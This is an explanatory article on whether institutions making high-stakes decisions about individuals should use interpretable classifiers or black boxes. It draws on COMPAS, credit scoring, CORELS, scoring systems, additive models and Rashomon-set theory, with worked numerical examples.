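# Interpretable versus black-box classifiers in high-stakes decisions about individuals

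## What is the choice between an interpretable model and a black box?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. Lenders use classifiers to estimate who will repay, courts and prisons to estimate who will reoffend, and benefit offices and banks to find the claims and payments most likely to be fraudulent. A person can read and check an interpretable model, so the model serves as its own explanation. A black box returns a score that outsiders cannot explain, because the model is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. People disagree about whether institutions should replace black boxes with interpretable models wherever a decision seriously affects an individual, or may keep them and add explanations afterwards.

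### From an application to a refusal

When a homeowner applies for a line of credit secured on her house, the lender knows her only as a row of recorded facts, or features. In 2018, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released about 10,000 such applications for a public competition, each with 23 features from credit-bureau records. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, used them to build a model whose calculations anyone can follow. The model estimates the chance that the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account.

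One of the features, the External Risk Estimate, is a number that is higher for safer applicants. The model adds 0.782 risk points if the value is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81. Everyone with a recorded value also gets −1.094 points. An applicant whose estimate is 33 gets all five amounts, which total 1.799 points. An applicant at 85 gets only the −1.094. The model scores the other features in a similar way and combines the points into a single estimate of risk.

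That estimate is not yet a decision. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which a yes becomes a no. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), which a US bank regulator wrote for its examiners, notes that each bank sets its cut-off to suit its own appetite for risk, so two banks with the same model can treat the same woman differently. The economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, write the lender's side of this as a gain *r* on each loan that the borrower repays and a loss *c* on each one that goes bad. If *p* is the probability of repayment, lending pays on average when *pr* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/(*r* + *c*). A bank that makes $1,000 on a good loan and loses $9,000 on a bad one should lend only where *p* is above 90 percent. (Nothing in that sum counts the cost to a person whom the bank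 wrongly refuses.)

Every decision then lands in one of four boxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people apply, that 20 of them would default, and that the bank refuses 25. "Positive" here means flagged for the bad outcome:

| | Would have defaulted | Would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 14 true positives | 11 false positives |
| Accepted | 6 false negatives | 69 true negatives |

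The bank got 83 of 100 decisions right, only three more than if it had lent to everybody. Of the 25 people it refused, 11 would have paid the money back. If the bank refused applicants at a lower level of estimated risk, it would catch more defaulters but also turn away more good borrowers. It will find out about its six false negatives when those borrowers default, but it will never find out about the 11 false positives because it didn't lend to them.

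Researchers usually report the AUC to compare models without fixing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Say two defaulters have risk scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three people who repaid have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If we pair each defaulter with each person who repaid, the defaulter has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

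The consequences of false positives and false negatives depend on the decision. In credit, a false positive is someone who would have repaid a loan but is refused one and cannot buy a house or start a business. A false negative is a loan on which the lender loses money. In criminal justice, the decision may be about bail, a sentence, parole or a security level. A false positive is someone who would have harmed nobody but stays locked up or under tighter control, and a false negative is a person who goes free and hurts someone. In fraud work, the decision is whether to stop a payment or open an investigation. A false positive is an honest claimant left without money, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that the office pays.

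A claim that a system is more "accurate" can leave unclear which of these boxes has changed. Michigan's prison department planned to begin testing a new system for assigning security levels at selected men's prisons on December 1, 2026. A prisoner's level affects how freely he can move and which activities and programs he can join. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that officials expect the system's predictions of future violence to be about 30 percent more accurate, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated the figure. A 30 percent drop in false positives would affect prisoners quite differently from a 30 percent drop in false negatives.

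### Too complicated, or secret

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons why a model may be a black box. It may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, like the credit model that Blattner and her co-authors built. That model adds up many decision trees over more than 500 features, learned from over 200,000 borrowers, and a person could not comprehend it even with access to the code. A model may also be proprietary, in which case outsiders cannot read it even if it is simple.

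Anyone who has a complicated but open model at least knows which features it uses and can run test cases through it, while an outsider may be unable to submit even a single query to a secret model. Some models are both complicated and secret, and Rudin points out that secrecy gives vendors a reason to make their models more complicated, since a rival could easily reverse-engineer a model with only a few terms.

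COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known secret model. The company Northpointe, now equivant, designed it to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the three bars a judge receives, which show the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. A separate part of the report assesses needs such as housing and treatment for substance abuse. The bars compare the defendant with people who have similar histories and do not give the likelihood that this particular person will reoffend. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still uses COMPAS from intake onwards, and the result influences which programs people enter and how the department supervises them.

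Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. All three bars on his risk assessment were high, and the sentencing judge mentioned the assessment among other reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis could see the bars and check 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and he could have objected to a wrong answer. He could not see how the answers became a score, because Northpointe, the developer, treats the weights as a trade secret. The judge had the same copy of the report and could not see this either. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to consider the score, within limits and with written warnings.

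COMPAS, the model Northpointe keeps secret, may not be very complicated. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for its violence score from the company's documentation. The score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales (history of violence, history of noncompliance, and work and education), and only the weights are missing. Rudin concludes that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it.

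Her own work complicates that judgement a little. If age entered the formula as documented, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. In data from Broward County, Florida, they lie on a curve. For the general score, they fall by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, but by only about 0.021 per year after 50. So the documentation may be wrong about the model. A sum with a curved term for age would still be readable, though. Only the company can say which version is right.

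Even the number of inputs to COMPAS is in dispute. Rudin and others say it uses more than 130 factors, whereas equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says the risk assessment uses six, and that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern needs. Neither figure gives the number of items behind the violence score, whose three subscales draw on 26 by Rudin and colleagues' reading of the documentation. The more items a score uses, the more likely it is to be affected by a clerical error. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, a score based on 26 entries has about a 23 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. That is well below the "more than half" that Rudin derives from 130 factors, but it would still affect many defendants.

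equivant cites an AUC of 0.70 as the increasingly accepted standard for risk tools like COMPAS. Given a randomly chosen person who reoffended and a randomly chosen person who did not, a tool at that standard fails to rank the first as higher risk about three times in ten.

### A readable model and an explanation made afterwards

Rudin describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained in a way that makes it useful to a person. For example, the model may have few terms, keep each feature's contribution separate, or never lower the risk when the number of missed payments rises. She offers no all-purpose definition, because what counts as readable depends on the field, and she treats interpretability as a spectrum. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method that someone applies to an existing black box to approximate its behaviour, divide a score among the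 features, or find a small change that would have altered the decision.

A model that imitates a black box can misrepresent how it works, as a dispute about COMPAS illustrates. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Part of their evidence was a statistical model fitted to the COMPAS scores, in which race still made a difference after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that this model imitated COMPAS without describing how it worked. Age and criminal history correlate with race, and ProPublica assumed that the effect of age was linear when it seems not to be, so its model could have attributed to race an effect of age. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls this kind of result a "how-possibly explanation", meaning that it gives one way in which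 the black box might work.

ProPublica's other main finding does not depend on any of this. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 Broward County defendants with what those people did over the next two years, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputes that analysis too, but counting false positives does not require knowing how a model works.

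Neither a readable model nor a faithful explanation shows what causes the predicted outcome. Chen and colleagues' model shows exactly why an applicant received 1.799 points for one feature, but not why people like her fall behind on their payments. Recidivism models give young people higher scores because young people in past data were arrested more often, and Rudin warns against interpreting the weight on age, or on any other feature, as a causal effect.

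### Rudin's thesis

The title of Cynthia Rudin's paper states her conclusion that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats her distinction between these two approaches as the one that organises the field.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. The belief that complicated models predict better is the main reason people accept them. When the data are a table of meaningful features, such as age, debt and prior arrests, she writes that simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. An interpretable model also lets the analyst find and fix mistakes in the data, which can make the next version more accurate. Rudin has worked on applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and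 reports that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the person reading it cannot tell which group her case is in. This problem is most serious for explanations that summarise a whole model, since an account of one decision need not match the model everywhere. Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Chen and colleagues describe credit-score notices that list a customer's low use of credit as a strength and having fewer than five open accounts as a possible risk. Without the calculation, she cannot know whether to borrow more or less.

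Rudin also worries that a black box's score is hard to combine with facts outside the database. She reports that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who sees only the scores may not know this, but would see the omission in an interpretable model and could allow for it.

She concedes that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack the analysts to build them. She also expects vendors to resist, since it is hard to charge for each use of a rule that fits on a card. She therefore proposes a mandate that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well.

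### The case for keeping the black box

The opposing view is that an institution should use the most accurate model it can get, and that outsiders should then explain and audit it. Blattner and colleagues make this case for lending. They imagine a regulator who can read a simple model in full but sees only a summary of a complicated one. The regulator can require lenders to use a simple model, or can allow a complicated one and reject it if the summary looks bad. They prove that requiring a simple model is the better policy only if the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's, or if a simple model performs nearly as well as a complicated one.

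They then tried both policies on credit-bureau data. Without regulation, a lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. When the regulator judged the complex model by a general summary of its behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. A summary aimed at the features most related to group differences reduced the gap to nearly zero. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and predicted default considerably worse.

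This result is serious because the black box did better on both fairness and prediction. But the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables, much cruder than the additive model Chen and colleagues built for the same kind of decision. The audit also serves a regulator who cares about averages. Even a perfect audit could leave a refused applicant with no idea whether the lender had made a mistake about her.

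The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Blattner and colleagues assume that a simple explanation loses information, but think a well-aimed one can keep the part that matters. Their theorem favours readable models when simplicity sacrifices little accuracy, which Rudin claims is usually the case. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found an average AUC of 0.917 for black boxes and 0.900 for an additive model across 13 datasets. At those averages, the black boxes would correctly rank about 17 more of every 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case. Selbæk and Hammer read the result as leaning against Rudin, but not as settling the debate, which also depends on auditing and appeal.

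## How does a classifier that gives its own reasons work?

To train a classifier, an analyst gives a computer past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm searches for the model that makes the fewest mistakes on them. To get a readable model, the analyst also penalises complexity. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) minimise the average error plus a constant *C* times a penalty for being hard to read, and the analyst can add strict limits as well. The penalty differs between the main families of model. It increases with each rule in a rule list or tree, and with each feature that is given points in a scoring system. Generalised additive models (GAMs) may use many features, but each must contribute separately.

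### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. A person reads from the top and stops at the first statement that fits. A decision tree splits people into branches instead, though anyone can rewrite a tree as a list or a list as a tree. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, look for the list with the lowest value of

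share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ (lambda) is 0.01, each rule adds the same penalty as getting 1 percent of past cases wrong, so an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least 1 percentage point to be worth including. Each training set from the Broward County, Florida, data had 6,217 people, so 1 percent is about 62 people. The penalty also excludes rules for small groups. At this λ, the best list never contains a rule that decides fewer than about 62 cases, however well it predicts them.

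Older methods such as CART and C4.5 choose one condition at a time, taking whichever helps most at that step. An early choice that looked good can require many later conditions to correct it, and Rudin warns that such a method might use 200 conditions where 5 would have been as accurate. If the result is poor, the analyst cannot tell whether no good short list of conditions exists or the method failed to find one.

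Angelino and colleagues built an algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), that finds a list and proves that no other list scores better. It starts from candidate conditions, about 122 for Broward County, such as being male and aged 18 to 20. Three of these can be chosen and ordered in about 1.8 million ways, and five in about 25 billion, so scoring every possible list is impractical.

CORELS can rule out most lists without building them, because the first matching rule decides a case and later rules cannot undo its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best list so far has three rules and gets 33 percent of cases wrong. With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, it scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. If the first four rules of another list already misclassify 32 percent of all cases, any list that begins with them scores at least 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.36. CORELS discards all such lists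 because none can beat the current best. It also drops rules that cover too few people. When two unfinished lists contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the more accurate one. The search ends when CORELS has scored or eliminated every list.

CORELS spends most of its running time proving that the list it has found is the best. On records of police stops in New York, with 46 candidate conditions and λ at 0.01, it found the best list in about a hundredth of a second and took 70 seconds to prove it was the best. With λ at 0.0025, which penalizes longer lists less, the whole run took almost 27 minutes.

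The proof applies only to the training cases, and only to lists made from the candidate conditions the analyst supplied. The score also treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, though a court or a lender may not.

For reoffending within two years in Broward County, CORELS produced this list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
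3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.

For everyone else, the prediction is no reoffending.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the list flags him. He can work out that it would not flag him if he had only one prior offence, or if he were 24 with the same record, because he would then match none of the three rules. He can also object that the first rule flags every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, while the list flags a 19-year-old woman only if she has more than three prior offences.

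The rules depend somewhat on which past cases the algorithm used. Angelino and colleagues repeated the search ten times with λ at 0.005, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Seven of the searches gave lists with three rules. The other three gave lists with an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Those three lists classify a 24-year-old with two prior offences as a likely reoffender, and the other seven do not. When the researchers allowed only age and prior offences as inputs, all ten searches gave the same list.

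Angelino and colleagues also let CORELS use conditions that mentioned race, and none of the best lists included one. The lists still produced more false positives among black defendants than among white ones, as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues point out that the black defendants in these data tended to be younger and had longer criminal records. A reader couldn't discover the difference in false positives from the rules alone, because it depends on the people to whom a court applies them.

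### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives a few points for each fact about a person and adds them up. Rudin traces the idea to at least the Burgess model of 1928, which gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" when predicting parole violations. Doctors still use many such scores. CHADS₂, which a panel of experts wrote by hand, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke.

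Other scores come from rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model, which can go badly wrong. If five features each have a weight of 0.4, they all round to zero, and the score ignores a person who has all five. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, search directly for whole-number points instead. Their method, SLIM, minimises

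share misclassified + *C*₀ × number of features with points + ε × total size of the points

where each feature's points must be a whole number, for instance from −10 to 10. *C*₀ is the most accuracy that SLIM will give up to remove a feature. The last term is so small that it only breaks ties. Giving two points to each of two features can produce the same predictions as giving one point to each, and SLIM then picks the smaller numbers. The analyst can also set hard limits, such as at most ten features or a maximum false positive rate. A fraud office could use such a limit to cap the share of honest claimants whom the score flags, and look for the most accurate score under that cap.

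SLIM gives a yes or a no, while its successor RiskSLIM gives a probability. As Rudin sets it out, RiskSLIM keeps the whole-number points and the charge for each feature, but it replaces the share misclassified with the average of

log(1 + e^(−*ys*))

Here *s* is the person's total score, and *y* is 1 if the predicted event happened and −1 if it did not. The more confident a wrong prediction was, the larger this quantity becomes. The total includes an intercept, a fixed number from which everyone starts, and the estimated risk is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If the intercept is −2 and a person has 3 points, then *s* is 1 and the risk is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent. If he reoffends, he adds 0.31 to the sum that RiskSLIM averages, and if he does not, he adds 1.31. With the same intercept, other totals give these risks:

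| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Rudin's example of a RiskSLIM model, which predicts arrest within three years of release, has only five terms, each worth 1 or −1. Moving up one point from the lowest score adds 15 percentage points of risk, and the next one-point increase adds 23, so a reader also needs the table that converts scores to risk.

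### Additive models

A GAM replaces each feature's points with a curve, which suits quantities such as debt and age that vary continuously:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

Here *p* is the probability, β₀ is the starting value, and each *f* is a curve for one feature, which the analyst reads at the person's value of that feature. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which converts to a probability in the same way as a RiskSLIM total. Suppose β₀ is −2 and the curves give a borrower +0.5 for income, +1.2 for debt and +0.8 for missed payments. Her total is 0.5, which converts to a risk of about 62 percent.

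The home-equity model that Chen and colleagues built has a curve of this sort for the External Risk Estimate. It falls in steps, with 1.799 points for estimates below 64, 1.017 for 64 to 70, 0.269 for 71 to 75, −0.326 for 76 to 80 and −1.094 for 81 and above. A lender can see that a higher estimate never raises the predicted risk.

Suppose the step for estimates from 71 to 75 were −0.5, because by chance few applicants in that range had defaulted. An applicant would then look safer if her estimate fell from 76 to 75. An analyst could fix this by replacing −0.5 with −0.326, which would add 0.174 risk points for everyone in that range and change nobody else's score. The analyst could not so easily predict the effects of altering one tree in a black box that mixes hundreds of features.

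An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns its curves by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees are usually a black box because one tree can mix several features. In a basic EBM, each tree uses only one feature, so all the trees for age add up to one curve for age.

A plain GAM adds the same amount to the log-odds for two prior offences whether the person is 22 or 50. A pairwise term, *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), gives each combination its own value, and the analyst can plot it as a map with one feature on each axis. How much this helps depends on the data. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) found that pairwise terms cut an EBM's typical error in predicting bicycle rentals from about 100 to 49. They raised the AUC by less than 0.01 on three classification tasks, which were predicting Titanic survival, income and diabetes.

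### When the readable model is hard to read

Pairwise terms add many plots. The EBM software that Koike used allows five pairs per feature by default, so a model with FICO's 23 features could have 23 curves and 115 maps, more than most loan officers would look at.

Koike also argues that the plots are often too irregular for an expert to compare with what she knows. The proposed alternative restricts every map to a single smooth hill or valley. One such model, which predicts survival on the Titanic, had three maps. For one passenger, they contributed 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Added to a starting value of −0.010, these give a score of about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13 percent chance of survival. Almost all of the score came from the map for age and class, on which adults in the lower class scored low.

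The evidence that EBM plots are unreadable is weak. Koike showed irregular curves from one dataset and did not test whether readers could check either kind of plot. The main accuracy tests also used models with 15 maps, so the three-map model is easier to read than the models that produced those scores. An odd spike is sometimes worth seeing, because if it comes from a data-entry error, a smooth hill would hide the kind of mistake that Rudin expects readable models to expose. The number of plots seems a stronger objection to EBMs than the irregularity of their curves.

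Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, complain that flexible curves may not give practitioners a concise rule to pass on. For classification, they allow each numerical feature at most one low and one high cut-off. In records of liver disease, one of their rules picks out patients whose bilirubin is at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of these, 58 percent had the most advanced stage of the disease, against 35 percent of all patients. The rule is easy to repeat, but it separates a patient at 5.9 from one at 6.0 and treats patients at 6 and 20 alike. Zhao and Welsch also fed their rules into a random forest, a black box made of many trees. It predicted better, but they acknowledge that the resulting model was no longer additive, although each rule was still readable.

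Size is a problem for trees and lists too. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. In a balanced tree with 200 end points, each person's path has only about eight questions, so they could check it even though nobody could take in the whole tree. A list of 200 rules is harder to check, because the 150th applies only to people who matched none of the first 149. In their survey, Rudin and colleagues distinguish models whose full calculation a person can understand from those understandable only in part, and they prefer the first kind for most tables of data.

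Correlated features can mislead a reader even when there are few plots and all of them are smooth. Suppose two measures of debt always rise and fall together. A GAM could give a heavily indebted applicant 2 points for the first measure and none for the second, or 1 for each, or 3 for the first and −1 for the second. Her total would be the same every time, but the last version would make the second kind of debt look as if it made her safer. Editing is also risky, because an analyst who flattens one curve that seems unfair may leave part of the same effect in the other, and if she retrains the model, the other curve can take over the whole effect. A penalty for each feature used would remove one of the two measures, though chance might decide which one stays. Koike leaves this problem, which statisticians call concurvity, to future work.

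### Readable last steps for foundation models

In 2026, two groups of researchers made only the last step of a model readable and kept a large neural network for the steps before it. The network is a tabular foundation model, which its developers train in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. A lender would give it a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, plus a new applicant's details, and it would predict the applicant's outcome without further training.

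*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) turns the prediction into a weighted average of past outcomes. A past case gets more weight the closer it is to the new one in the network's internal representation. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, a new applicant's estimated risk is 0.7. The reason for refusing her would be that similar borrowers had defaulted.

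There may be many of those people. Miftachov and colleagues measure how many cases a prediction effectively rests on, which is 2.8 for the three weights above and would be 3 if they were equal. Across 55 datasets, one of their tuned versions spread its weights over the equivalent of about 29 percent of the past cases on average, which would be 2,900 people in a file of 10,000 borrowers. A version that used only the five nearest cases gave a list short enough to inspect, but its accuracy was 81.3 percent, against 82.8 percent with a tuned number of neighbours.

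Even with five cases, a reader can see which ones the network placed nearby but not why. Miftachov and colleagues needed a separate analysis to find that, on a diabetes dataset, the neighbours resembled the patient especially closely in glucose and body-mass index, which makes medical sense. A bank could also hardly show a refused applicant the files of five other customers.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, a model that gives reasons in terms of features. TICL³ starts with one weighted sum for everybody. It then uses the foundation model to pick the 400 past cases most similar to the new person and fits a correction to them, which produces a formula for her alone. Each feature contributes its weight times the difference between her value and the average. If income has a weight of −0.02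 per $1,000 and she earns $10,000 less than average, income adds 0.2 to her score for default. Her score is exactly the sum of these contributions and a baseline.

Because the sum produces the prediction, these reasons accurately describe the last step of the calculation. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons do not show how a feature affected the choice of the 400 cases or the weights, so a feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced the result. The formulas are also fitted to the foundation model's predictions for past cases, not directly to the outcomes, so they can inherit its mistakes. In tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew which features determined the outcome, the largest weights matched those features only moderately, with an average score of 0.54 where 1 would be a perfect match. A faster variant gave every feature a contribution of zero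 in 44 percent of the real cases tested.

A court could publish the CORELS list, and a defendant could read it before anyone assessed him. TICL³ fits a new formula for each person, so a loan applicant cannot read hers until the lender has scored her, and the next applicant's formula may weight income differently.

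## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

On tabular data about people, the best interpretable models usually rank cases almost as well as the best black boxes. In the studies below, the gap in AUC is mostly between zero and 0.02. Models short enough to fit on a card sometimes lose much more. There is a mathematical argument that the gap should be small, but it depends on conditions that are hard to check.

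### Why a good simple model often exists

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the idea into a definition. Take a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let *L*(*f*) be the average loss of a model *f* on the training data, for instance the share of cases it gets wrong, and let *f*\* be the model in the class with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

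*R*(*F*, θ) = all *f* in *F* for which *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ

where θ (theta) is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best tree gets 30 percent of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 31 percent wrong. So "about equally good" already allows for some loss. Over 100,000 decisions, one percentage point is 1,000 extra mistakes.

Suppose the class of complicated models contains a simpler class, as the class of deep trees contains shallow trees. We can measure the distance between two classifiers by the share of cases on which they disagree. If two models disagree on 1 percent of cases, their error rates differ by at most 1 percentage point. So if every good complicated model has a simple model within a distance of 0.01, a good complicated model with a 30 percent error rate has a simple neighbour with an error rate of at most 31 percent.

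The size of the Rashomon set affects how many such simple models there are. If each good complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ (delta), then a ball of radius δ around each one contains a simple model. Balls around models more than 2δ apart can't overlap, so there are at least as many different simple models as such balls. The largest possible number of these balls is called the packing number. A larger Rashomon set has room for more of them, so the analyst has more simple models to choose from. One of them may also be fairer, or avoid lowering a borrower's predicted risk when she misses a payment.

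This argument depends mostly on the assumption that every good complicated model has a simple neighbour. If that is true, choosing a simple model gives up little accuracy, however big the set is. Semenova and her co-authors have a second argument in which size matters more. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 models are good, and that the simple ones are a random sample of the 100,000. With 526 simple models, the chance that at least one is good is over 99 percent. If only 0.1 percent of the models were good, it would take about 5,000 simple ones to reach the same chance. Semenova and her colleagues acknowledge that nobody really picks simple models at random. They use random sampling as a stand-in for a simple class that is spread fairly evenly through the complicated one.

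They also acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data, and they suggest an indirect sign. If several very different standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a simple model is probably worth the computing time. The search can still fail, because finding the best short tree or scoring system is computationally hard even when a good one exists.

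### Why noisy outcomes help

Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job next spring, which no record can show on the day of his release. Such randomness is called noise. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noise leads to simpler models in four steps.

1. Noise makes a model's losses more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 percent of people. Its loss is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else, which gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance now reverses 20 percent of the outcomes, the model is wrong 26 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and the variance rises to 0.19.
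2. More variable losses make performance on past cases a worse guide to performance on new ones. The main term in their bound on the difference grows with √(σ²/*n*), where σ² is the variance and *n* is the number of cases.
3. The analyst tests her model on cases she held back, sees that the complicated version does worse there, and chooses a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell.
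4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best one. As trees get deeper, the number of possible trees grows faster than the number of good ones. The researchers found this pattern in trees and linear models across 19 datasets.

Step 4 compares each model only with the best in its own class. Most shallow trees could be about as good as the best shallow tree even if all of them were worse than a deep tree. The case for simple models therefore depends on step 3, which requires the simpler class to do better on the held-back cases.

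The number of cases also matters. With 100 times as many, √(σ²/*n*) is ten times smaller, so a model can be more complicated before it starts to do worse on new people. A black box might then be more accurate than an interpretable model even on a noisy problem. Semenova and colleagues say that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. In one experiment, they reversed up to 25 percent of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of near-best trees rose on average.

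The argument is weakest where there is little noise. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the example of recognising objects in pictures. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, and very complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems. But she also writes that these networks have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't", which is a stronger claim than the theory supports. The theory gives conditions under which a simple model comes close to the best one, and someone still has to check whether a particular dataset meets them.

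Fraud is hard to place in this distinction. Whether a claim is false is already settled when the office examines it, unlike whether a borrower will default next year. But if the office has only a few facts about the claimant, the outcome will still look noisy. With much more detailed records, detecting fraud might be more like classifying the photograph, and a complicated model could have more patterns to find.

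### Predicting who will reoffend

In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) compared nine methods of predicting what prisoners would be arrested for in the three years after release. The methods included random forests, boosted trees and SLIM, which produces whole-number scoring systems. The researchers used records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 US states in 1994, with 48 yes-or-no facts about each, and kept a third of the prisoners aside for testing. They predicted six outcomes, from arrest for any crime to arrest for fatal violence. The SLIM models could give points to at most eight facts.

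| Arrest for | Best AUC of any method | SLIM |
|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Drug offence | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| General violence | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Domestic violence | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Sexual violence | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fatal violence | 0.70 | 0.62 |

For the first five outcomes, SLIM was within 0.02 of the best method. For fatal violence, it ranked about 80 fewer of every 1,000 pairs correctly than the best method did. That figure is uncertain because only 0.7 percent of the prisoners, roughly 240 people, were arrested for fatal violence, and about 80 of them would have been in the test group. But this is the outcome a parole board would most want to predict. The true gap could be larger, because the black boxes were also limited to yes-or-no facts. When Zeng and colleagues added numerical versions of these facts, one black box's score for fatal violence improved by 7.7 percent.

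Interpretable methods varied in accuracy. CART and C5.0, two older methods for growing trees and rules, did no better than guessing when predicting sexual and fatal violence. An analyst who tried only CART might have concluded that interpretable models don't work. Random forests, a black box, also did no better than guessing on fatal violence, scoring 0.50, so complexity did not guarantee accuracy.

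The SLIM model that predicts arrest for any crime uses five facts about a person. It adds 2 points for being 18 to 24 at release, 2 for at least five prior arrests and 1 for a prior arrest for a misdemeanour. It subtracts 1 point for having no prior arrests and 1 for being 40 or over. It predicts an arrest if the total is above 1. On the test cases, it flagged 77 percent of the people who were later arrested and 45 percent of those who were not. An interpretable model can match the accuracy of the best black box and still misclassify many people, because the black box misclassifies many people too.

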